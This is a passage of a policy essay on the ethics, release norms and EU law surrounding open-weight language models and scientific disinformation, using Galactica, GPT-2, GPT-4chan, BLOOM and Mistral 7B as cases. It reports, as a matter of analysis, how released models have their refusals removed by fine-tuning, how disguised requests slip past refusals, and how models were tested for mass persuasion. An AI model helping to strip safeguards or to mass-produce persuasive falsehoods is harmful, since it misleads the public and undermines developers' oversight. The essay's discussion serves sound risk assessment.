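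Language models differ from dangerous biology largely in how much harm a single misuse can do. In 2005 researchers published the remaining genetic sequences of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, and others used the complete genome to reconstruct the virus. Two years later, the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid treated the possible misuse of this kind of research as a moral problem for the researchers themselves, even though someone else would have to do the harm. A single misuse of such a sequence could be a catastrophe, so even a small chance of it is a serious reason not to publish. Fake vaccine studies do harm mainly when many of them reach many people, and one alone will usually do little or nothing. The combined harm is enough to justify precautions that are easy to take, but the small effect of each study makes it harder to argue that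 every model capable of writing one should stay private.

A developer's advertising matters mainly for honest errors. Meta said that Galactica could organise scientific knowledge, and some visitors to the demo would have trusted its answers for that reason. If one of them had come to believe something false about a vaccine, Meta would have been more to blame than if it had presented the model as an experiment. A propagandist doesn't need to believe the advertising, and will usually hide that a model wrote the text. The exception is someone who builds a health chatbot on the model and uses the model's reputation to gain visitors' trust. Meta's grand claims for Galactica therefore count heavily against how it ran the demo, but much less against its decision to publish the weights.

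### If somebody else would release a model anyway

A developer may accept all this and still argue that withholding the model would change nothing, because someone else would soon release a similar one. This argument can apply even if no similar model exists yet, unlike the argument that a release adds little to existing models. The case of GPT-2 offers some support, since other people reproduced the model within months of OpenAI's decision to withhold it.

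The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such reasoning in a 1975 essay, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), roughly "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country would do better not to develop them, but says, correctly, that another scientist would take the job. Glover points out that a hired killer or a concentration camp guard could use the same defence, since someone else could always be found for those jobs. Most people wouldn't take the defence seriously in those cases, but it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts only by their consequences.

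Glover separates the claim that an act makes no difference from the claim that it makes only a tiny one, and answers the second claim with a story. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They later feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person who adds to it is responsible for a share, even if that share is too small to notice.

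The story of the bandits who each take too few beans from any one villager to be noticed applies to a series of open models that each make disinformation slightly cheaper. No developer in the series can excuse itself by saying that its own contribution was too small to detect. The story doesn't apply to a developer that another would fully replace, because the villagers gain nothing if one bandit stays home and a replacement takes the same beans.

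In cases of full replacement, Glover considers side effects. A weapons scientist who refuses the job could do more useful research elsewhere, which the person who takes the job instead might not have done. Accepting the job also lends it some respectability among colleagues, and refusing it on principle may slightly improve the moral climate of science. Similarly, a developer could spend its effort testing a model for misuse, and its refusal to release an unguarded one might influence others. That influence depends on who refuses. Glover contrasts most people with someone as famous as Bertrand Russell, whose choices attract attention. Meta's choices also attract attention, while a small unknown laboratory's probably don't.

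Some side effects reinforce themselves. When people lose confidence in a currency, fewer buy it, which reduces confidence further. Glover calls such processes spirals and notes that people usually can't predict where one will begin or how fast it will go. Releasing models without safeguards might start a spiral if each release made the next easier to defend. But Glover accepts that side effects won't always be enough reason to refuse. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospect of work might do no harm overall by taking a weapons job.

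People who find that conclusion repellent may prefer a principle that Glover takes from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture. Solzhenitsyn said that a simple, brave person can refuse to take part in a lie, even if the lie conquers the world without that person's help. The principle suits disinformation unusually well, but Glover distrusts it because it can let people preserve their own integrity while others suffer. In an example from Bernard Williams, a traveller can save nineteen captives by shooting one, and all twenty will die if the traveller refuses. Glover also thinks the principle depends on a doubtful distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it.

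A case like Williams's would arise if a careful developer held back and a careless one took its place. The careful developer could then argue that releasing its own model would draw users away from a worse one. This might be a good argument for releasing a model that refuses to fabricate studies. It doesn't support a developer that leaves refusals out, because that developer would be the careless one.

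Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Suppose two developers release equally good models on the same day, and a group uses one of them to spread falsehoods. Either developer can truthfully say that the group would have done the same without its model. But if both had held back, the group might have spread far fewer falsehoods. On Parfit's view, the availability of the other model doesn't by itself excuse either developer. His view is less helpful to a developer that has no influence over its rival and wants to know what its own refusal would achieve.

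Later philosophers have tried to answer that question with probabilities. Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that people should count the chance, however small, that their act will make a difference to the outcome. Julia Nefsky replied that in some cases no single act makes a difference, so there may be no such chance to count. Kagan's approach is easier to apply to model releases than to many of the cases they discuss, because a developer is usually unsure whether and when a rival will act.

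Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unguarded model prevents 200 vaccinations a year for as long as nobody else offers an equivalent. Its developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival will release an equivalent in six months and a 10% chance that nobody will within the year. Releasing the model now prevents 100 vaccinations if the rival appears and 200 if it doesn't, so the expected loss over the year is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110 vaccinations. That is more than half of the 200, even though the developer is 90% sure that a rival will appear. The developer would be fully excused only if the rival were certain to release its model at the same moment.

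### What researchers think

Researchers don't agree on how far developers are responsible for misuse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) says that about half of language researchers think professionals should be responsible for downstream misuse of a system they release publicly. The figure comes from a survey conducted in May and June 2022 and reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). Of the respondents who took a side, 59% agreed, at least weakly, that it is unethical for researchers to build and release a system that others can easily put to harmful use. Women agreed more often than men (74% against 53%).

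The survey question differs slightly from the one Solaiman describes. A respondent could think it wrong to release such a system but blame only the misuser for the harm, or accept the release and still hold the developer responsible for the results. Michael and colleagues intended the question to measure how far researchers feel responsible for downstream misuse, but they admit that it is vague, since the answer depends on how easy the misuse is and how the developer releases the system. Their results cover 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible, and Americans were heavily overrepresented.

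In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a newer and much larger survey that asked about responsibility more directly. In summer 2024, 4,260 AI researchers responded. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for their real-world impacts. Most also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, a term the survey left undefined. If both results describe the same respondents, at least one in six must have agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, since a developer can accept responsibility for a release and still think it was right. The response rate was only 7.6%, so people interested in such questions may be overrepresented.

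Disinformation was among the three harms that these researchers selected most often from a list, as it was for the British public in an earlier poll. But when O'Donovan and colleagues asked the researchers for their single biggest worry, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned what users do with AI, such as using it maliciously or uncritically. Fewer concerned the technology itself or the people who make it. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for research and society answers for how people use it. This is close to the excuse that misuse is other people's fault, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that two thirds accepted responsibility. An earlier report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), adds that the public and researchers have different views on who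 should make sure that people use AI safely.

Researchers who worry about misuse often do little about it. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77% of respondents considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevent misuse, respondents most often said they took no steps (31.8%). Only 37.5% felt positive about the support from their institutions. Respondents mostly discussed misuse while planning a project or writing it up, and less often after submitting the paper. Kaffee and colleagues would like researchers to consider it in the later stages too, because the dangers are often clearer once a system exists. For an open-weight model, the best time is probably after training and before the upload, when the developer can test what the model will write and still decide not to publish it.

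## What release norms ask of a developer

AI researchers have worked out what they expect of one another by arguing over particular releases, and no single set of rules for publishing weights binds every developer. Several of these arguments took place before Meta published Galactica in November 2022, so Meta could have drawn on them.

### GPT-2 and release in stages

The first big argument over release was about disinformation. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion weights, but said it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It published a version with 124 million weights instead, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. This became the standard example of staged release, in which a developer gradually releases larger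 versions of a model, or gives more people access to it, while watching for misuse.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model drew immediate disagreement. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that AI research can't make lasting progress unless researchers consider how others might misuse their models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a fast.ai essay, argued for publishing the model, a position its author felt had received little thoughtful attention. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, but didn't say whether withholding the model was right.

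OpenAI spent the next nine months looking for evidence of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorted possible misusers into three groups: unskilled people with few resources, people who could program well enough to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as states. They watched online forums where people had organised disinformation and abuse. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to publicity around the announcement and which had died down by mid-May. They found no sign that anyone had written code to misuse it.

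This was reassuring only about the first two groups. Solaiman and colleagues thought the third group had the most resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2, and admitted they could not easily observe it. They concluded that staged release mainly affects people with low or moderate skills, which is largely true of refusals as well.

OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. According to OpenAI, the version with 355 million weights scored 6.07, the one with 774 million 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the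 full model. This argument measured marginal risk against OpenAI's own previous release. The increase from the 355-million-weight version, which OpenAI had published in May, was more than four times as large.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2* how two master's students with no experience of language modelling replicated the largest version, using about $50,000 of computing that Google provided. The students published their weights before OpenAI did. They argued that withholding a model protects nobody if it is this easy to copy, and that models like GPT-2 are the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Another student, Connor Leahy, announced plans to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to researchers.

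The students were right that the delay could not last. Their argument about detection is weaker, because OpenAI had already published a large set of GPT-2's outputs so people could train detectors without the full model. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was finishing its staged release partly to give the field a complete test case.

Solaiman and colleagues struggled to weigh harms against benefits before publication. They called for a framework for doing so, for shared arrangements that let outsiders help assess risks, and for better communication between laboratories. Before the announcement, OpenAI had not known whether anyone else was about to publish a similar model, though the answer affected how much good withholding its own would do.

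Some developers adopted parts of the approach. The developers of GROVER, a model that writes fake news, studied how people might misuse it and gave other researchers early access. Salesforce published its CTRL model with an analysis of how such models might affect society. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during a staged release, with a neutral body choosing who gets early access. If the developer chose, auditors might withhold unflattering results for fear of losing access to the next model.

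OpenAI moved away from publishing weights with GPT-3, which it offered only through its own service. It later told the US government that it did this because it could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to have harmful uses.

### GPT-4chan and the burden of proof

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on millions of posts from /pol/, a 4chan message board known for racist and extremist content. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to post more than 30,000 messages on the board without telling its users that a machine had written them. He also published the model's weights on Hugging Face.

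Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled it. According to Fortune (2022), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment with the posts "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have discouraged it if Kilcher had asked. Kilcher demanded that critics name a concrete instance of harm, and complained that one had ignored the question twice.

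Percy Liang and Rob Reich, two Stanford professors, responded with a public condemnation that 360 people had signed by early July. They accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but objected that Kilcher had deployed the bot deceptively and, by his own account, as a prank. They did not name a victim either. In their view, Kilcher needed a good reason for deploying the bot as he did, whether or not anyone could prove harm.

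This is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, since harm from some 30,000 posts among millions would be almost impossible to trace. But the statement concerned the posts more than the weights, and its signatories, who included Joelle Pineau of Meta, said that the field still lacked shared norms for developing and deploying such models. Five months later, Meta could offer a much better reason for releasing Galactica than a prank, so it did not obviously break the standard Pineau had endorsed.

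### BLOOM and conditions on use

The research collaboration BigScience built BLOOM, the large open model that Meta later compared with Galactica, and wrote a licence for its weights intended to balance openness with responsible use. The licence lets people use, alter and share BLOOM freely if they respect a list of restrictions and pass these on with any altered version. Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes it as the first licence of its type designed for models, at a time when the main alternative was to close access.

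The licence prohibits verifiably false information only when the user's purpose is to harm others. In *Could I generate sample disinformation for research purposes?*, a researcher posting as Infinity1337 asked whether the licence allowed this and learned that it did. The licence also requires users to disclose that a machine wrote the text.

A test of purpose allows a researcher to generate false texts to train a detector. It could also allow a supplement seller to generate a false article about vaccines, because the seller could say the purpose was to make money. The disclosure clause would apply to the seller more easily, but some users thought it was too broad. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion opened by yjernite, one user raised a "serious concern" about the clause because it applied in any context, from tweets to chatbots.

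Like any licence, BLOOM's depended on users obeying it. But it shows that by the summer of 2022 a developer could release a large model openly and still prohibit people from using it for harmful falsehoods. Galactica's licence did not include such a prohibition.

### LLaMA, Mistral and two ways of giving up control

Restricting downloads has not reliably kept model weights private. Stability AI had planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to Solaiman. Meta's LLaMA leaked about a week after its restricted release in 2023. OpenAI had noticed when it shared GPT-2 that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. Neither leak shows that restricting access is pointless, but a developer who relies on it should decide beforehand whether it could accept the model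 becoming public.

In September 2023 the French company Mistral AI released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a download link on social media, with a licence that puts no limits on use. It also released a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and said that this version had no moderation mechanisms. The company hoped to work with others on adding some.

Mistral's release is a clearer test than Galactica of whether leaving safeguards out is defensible. Galactica was a base model, but Mistral was already fine-tuning its model on instructions and could have included examples of refusals with little extra work. Mistral was at least honest about the omission, which helped businesses building on the model know what to add. But anyone looking for an unguarded model could also learn from the notice that they had found one, and disclosure doesn't protect anyone from people who use a model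 in bad faith.

### What developers test now

Since 2023, several leading developers have published safety frameworks that set out how they will test their most advanced models and respond to the results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these frameworks as sets of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has passed a threshold in some area of risk, the developer applies safeguards it has chosen in advance. At a high threshold, it may not release the model publicly.

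Nearly all the frameworks published by April 2026 set thresholds for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They cover disinformation much less consistently. OpenAI's framework originally tracked persuasion, but the company removed that category in April 2025, saying it would address persuasion by other means, such as restricting the use of its products in political campaigns and investigating influence operations. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that several developers added sections on manipulation and other subjects in 2025, though most frameworks still concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously.

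These alternatives suit a closed model but are of little use for one that people run on their own computers. Four months after the change, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it as a malicious user might, to find out how dangerous it could become in biology and cybersecurity. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, Zhang reports, the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The researchers concluded that the release could add some new biological capability, and the company went ahead with it. These tests were unusually thorough for an open-weight model, but they did not cover persuasion or disinformation.

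Most developers report less. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the ten most downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025, one from each developer. Six developers mentioned curating training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss's developer reported testing altered weights, and none reported a staged release. Developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders can't assess the unreported work.

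Some signs of change appeared in 2026. Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened its online service more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The documentation for its earlier GLM-4.5 had mentioned none of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for. Z.AI helped write the framework that presents GLM-5.3 as a good example, so this is partly the company's account of itself. Tse and colleagues don't say whether the evaluations covered disinformation, and the choice of security partners suggests that hacking was the main concern.

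The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has directly tested how well models persuade. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposes an early-warning threshold, or "yellow line", at a 60% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded it in conversations with people. When models tried to persuade other models, nearly all exceeded it, with success rates above 80%. These included QwQ-32B, which anyone can download.

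The researchers could not say whether any model had crossed their "red line" of unacceptable mass manipulation, because they tested only single, short sessions and an influence campaign can last for months. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers ten newer models and proposes a training method that makes models harder to talk out of a position. That might help a chatbot resist a user who insists that vaccines cause autism, but it would be less help against an owner who instructs the model to argue that they do.

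### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It is a companion to a general framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai laboratory. Many measures in the general framework assume that the developer still controls the model after release, and Tse and colleagues work out what to do when the developer doesn't.

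The framework has six stages. A developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds for unacceptable risk, analyses the model, evaluates the results, reduces the risks and assigns responsibility for overseeing the process. The evaluation puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

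Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds should be stricter for open-weight models, since a developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. They set the margin of safety by considering four dimensions together:

- The deployment environment is where and under what oversight people will use the model. With open weights this could be anything from a hospital to an anonymous website.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like the developer's own.
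- Enabling capability is what the model can do, including after a well-resourced team has fine-tuned it for harm.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example because people have learned to recognise misinformation.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one country or year and not in another. For instance, a model that writes convincing attacks on the measles vaccine would be more dangerous during an outbreak in a place where few people trust their doctors.

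Tse and colleagues warn against considering each threat source separately, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. CopyCop's operators seem to have benefited in this way from someone else's changes to Llama 3. A developer who asks only whether an anti-vaccine group could remove the refusals itself would underestimate the risk.

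But the framework gives no scale for any of the four dimensions and no rule for combining them beyond an overall judgment. Two developers could place the same model in different zones, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that different actors will reach different conclusions.

The release norms include large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation among the dangers that could stop a release, but leave the exact red lines to the general framework. They also warn that open weights make persuasion and manipulation campaigns easier, because platforms and fact-checkers can't rely on watermarks to identify the model's text. Their advice on reducing risk has no measures specifically for persuasion. Its most promising measure, filtering the training data, works better for removing knowledge about weapons than for stopping a model from writing falsehoods.

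If the yellow line for persuasion stayed where the Shanghai laboratory set it in 2025, many open-weight models would fall in the yellow zone for persuasion alone. Their developers would then have to restrict access or release the models in stages. Few of them did so in 2025, judging by the documentation that Casper and colleagues examined. Either the line is too low to be useful, or normal practice falls well short of the framework. Since a 60% success rate in a short test is weak evidence about harm outside the laboratory, the line is probably too low to decide a release by itself.

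The framework's scope is a bigger problem when it comes to disinformation. It covers only models whose abilities in risky areas match or approach the best available, and recommends lighter treatment for models well below that level. This is sensible for weapons, where only the most capable models are likely to add much, but propagandists can use much weaker models. The models that CopyCop very likely used had 8 billion weights, and so did the one that moved political opinions by about 6 points in Hackenburg's experiments. A developer could follow the framework exactly and publish a model of that size without considering disinformation about vaccines.

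### What researchers don't yet know how to do

Much of this advice is hard to carry out, as Casper and colleagues' list of 16 open technical problems shows. Tse and colleagues, who cite the list, say developers need to test a model under malicious fine-tuning before publishing its weights. But according to Casper and colleagues, there is no standard procedure for such tests. A safeguard that withstands one attack may fail against another, and the results can change with details such as the learning rate or the choice of training examples. Trying every combination would take too much computing power.

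Monitoring models after release is also difficult. Researchers using current methods would need millions of comparisons to work out which models on a site like Hugging Face derive from which others. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence instead, such as how people misuse similar closed models. OpenAI's reports on influence operations could provide such evidence about disinformation.

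The two documents differ most over simple safeguards. Casper and colleagues focus on techniques that are especially important for open weights, so they leave out ordinary refusal training and filters, which users can easily undo. Tse and colleagues still recommend publishing filters alongside the weights, because filters help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users. Their advice is more relevant to disinformation, where casual users matter more than they do for weapons.

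### Where the norms agree

Despite their different subjects, these cases and documents have five expectations in common:

1. The developer assesses misuse before publishing the weights. It considers who might misuse the model and tests what they could do with it, including after altering it.
2. It documents the model, so that outsiders can see how it was made and tested and can check the results.
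3. It states the model's limits, both what the model does badly and what people should not use it for.
4. It adopts safeguards in proportion to the risk, which may mean training in refusals, releasing the model in stages or, in the worst case, keeping it private.
5. It plans for what happens after release, including how people can report misuse and what the developer, the hosting site and others will do about it.

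The first expectation needs some adjustment for disinformation. Developers test for weapons risks by checking whether a model has a rare and dangerous ability. Almost any fluent model can write a false article about a vaccine, so a developer learns very little from finding that a new one can. The developer would learn more by measuring how often the model invents studies on request, how easily disguised requests get past its refusals, and whether people find its output more persuasive than an older open model's.

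Zhang argues that developers usually leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposes specifying six attributes before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang developed this advice for weapons and cyberattacks, but it would also help with scientific disinformation. An anti-vaccine group might have little technical skill or money but years to spend and an existing audience. A test designed around a state agency would not show what such a group gains from a model that works well without any adjustment.

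### Where they conflict

Developers and their critics still disagree about what to do when there is little evidence. OpenAI published GPT-2 after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and Kilcher demanded proof of harm, but the signatories of the statement against GPT-4chan expected a justification before any harm was proven. Better testing won't fully settle this. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Requiring proof of safety would therefore prevent any release, but by the time harm is proven, it is too late to withdraw the weights. Comparing the model with what is already available is a workable compromise if the developer doesn't choose only the most flattering baseline.

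Staged release also conflicts with fair access. Solaiman and colleagues found that each agreement to share GPT-2 took detailed negotiation, and worried about researchers who could not afford to train such models themselves. A neutral board could reduce favouritism, but it would need funding and developers would have to accept its choices. There is also no agreed length for each stage. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, and a competitor may publish a similar model in the meantime.

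Openness about risks can cause problems. OpenAI published its detector for GPT-2's text to help other researchers, and acknowledged that it would also help people evade detection. The talk of misuse it found online seems to have been a reaction to its own warnings. Yet keeping test results secret would leave outsiders with only the developer's word, which was EFF's complaint in 2019. Casper and colleagues add that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently protect researchers who test their safeguards in good faith, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way. The case for publishing results is fairly strong for disinformation, because a report that a model will invent vaccine studies helps a propagandist much less than a report on how to get weapons instructions out of it would help a terrorist.

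Developers also disagree about licences. BigScience thought a responsible licence should forbid harmful uses, whereas Mistral chose one that allows any use. A ban on harmful falsehoods would give a hosting site clear grounds for removing an altered version of a model built to produce them, though it wouldn't stop a determined propagandist. It may also leave honest users, such as the researcher who asked about BLOOM, unsure whether their work is allowed.

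### Galactica by the standards of 2022 and 2026

It would be unfair to judge Meta by tests and frameworks that did not exist when it published Galactica. The table separates what a careful developer could have known in November 2022 from what people expect now.

| Expectation | What Meta did | Practice by November 2022 | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess misuse first | Tested truthfulness and bias, but not deliberate misuse | OpenAI and the makers of GROVER had studied misuse in 2019 | Leading developers test for weapons and hacking, but seldom for disinformation |
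| Document the model | Published a detailed paper and a model card | Model cards were already in use | Much the same, with more demand for safety results |
| State the limits | Warned of false output, but advertised a source of knowledge | BLOOM's licence listed forbidden uses | Lists of forbidden uses are a common recommendation |
| Add proportionate safeguards | Put a filter on the demo and none in the weights | Staged release was a known option | Refusals are routine in assistants; staging is still rare |
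| Plan for after release | Took down the demo and left the weights up | OpenAI had watched for misuse between stages | Frameworks recommend monitoring and reporting of incidents |

By the standards of 2022, Meta did well on documentation and badly on assessing misuse. OpenAI had spent nine months studying how people might misuse a model with 1.5 billion weights. Meta published a model 80 times as large, along with all the smaller versions, on a single day and without any such study. The risk of disinformation was already known, since it had been the main worry about GPT-2. But many researchers disputed the recommendation to stage releases, and the students who copied GPT-2 had shown that a delay might achieve little. Leaving refusals out of a base model was also normal at the time. Meta's clearest failing was therefore that it didn't study deliberate misuse before publishing.

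If a developer released Galactica unchanged in 2026, it would be so far behind the best models that Tse and colleagues' framework would not cover it. Most people would ask only for decent documentation and honest advertising, and the release would add almost nothing to what propagandists can already download.

If a developer instead published a science model as advanced for 2026 as Galactica was for 2022, people would expect the developer to do far more, including fine-tuning the model for harm, measuring the results, showing them to outside experts, and perhaps opening access in stages. Going by what developers test now, though, nearly all of this work would concern biological weapons and hacking, so the model could pass every test and still write up a fake vaccine trial for anyone who asked.

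## What the law asks of a developer

Neither the European Union nor the United States appears to have a law requiring every open-weight model to include safeguards against scientific disinformation. The EU comes closest, with duties for developers of the most advanced models. No court seems to have ruled on whether the developer of a downloaded model must compensate people harmed when someone else uses it to spread vaccine disinformation. A developer who deserves some moral blame may still have no legal liability.

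### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Giving a model away counts as placing it on the market if the developer does it as part of a commercial activity, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ calculations, unless it can do only a narrow range of tasks.

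Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token. The largest Galactica model had 120 billion weights and trained on about 450 billion tokens, counting repeats, so training it took about 3 × 10²³ calculations. The model would therefore probably qualify if Meta released it today, although Meta could argue that a model for science is too narrow.

The table lists the main duties, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 53* and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

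| Duty | Most models | Models under a free and open-source licence | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them | No | No | Yes |

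Only the last duty concerns what people might do with the model. The others require a developer to record how it tested the model, but not to test for disinformation.

To get the exemption in the third column, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and share it. A ban on commercial use disqualifies a licence, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, so Galactica would not have been exempt. Mistral 7B fits the exemption much better because its licence is unrestricted. Mistral's decision to leave out moderation would make no difference, because the exemption depends on how freely people can use a model, not how safe it is.

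### Systemic risk and harmful manipulation

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these extra duties, according to a document published by the Future of Life Institute.

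Most of the models propagandists need are well below the threshold. CopyCop very likely used the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 7 × 10²³ calculations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

The European Commission lists "disinformation at scale" among the possible systemic risks of models above the EU AI Act's compute threshold. The code of practice, which the Commission describes as voluntary, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

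The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. This would cover a campaign to frighten a country's parents away from a vaccine, but not a fake study that one parent posts in a local group or a model's accidental error.

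Signatories agree not to release a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. They also agree to use safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. Refusals alone would rarely meet that standard in a downloaded model. But signatories need only the safeguards necessary to make the risk acceptable. A developer who believes that persuasive text does little harm without an audience could argue that the risk is acceptable with no safeguards against disinformation. Before the release, the developer would have to justify this in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

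The code also lightens some duties for a model that is at least as safe as an approved reference model. For example, the developer need not give outside evaluators access to it. Models marketed before the code's publication in July 2025 can serve as references if the developer knows enough about them. Relying on a reference model saves developers from repeating work, but it has the same weakness as measuring marginal risk against last year's model.

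### Amendments and enforcement

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU's amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and mostly postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI. They left the duties in Article 53 unchanged.

One amendment to the AI Act shows what a legal duty to include safeguards can look like. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. While legislators were negotiating the ban, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, supported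 reasonable safeguards but warned that overregulation could harm open-source development. There is no similar ban for disinformation, and one would be much harder to write. A court can usually tell whether an image is sexual and whether the person consented, but it would need a standard of scientific truth to judge a claim about vaccines.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It can also demand that a developer reduce a risk or withdraw or recall a model, although a recall would not reach downloaded copies. The Commission says it will start with technical discussions with developers, and it does not seem to have announced a formal case against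 any of them under these powers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the Commission's investigation of sexual images made with Grok, but that investigation concerns the social media platform X and uses a different law.

### Compensation under EU law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective products, even if they were not careless. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers only products marketed after that date, so it does not apply to Galactica or Llama 3.

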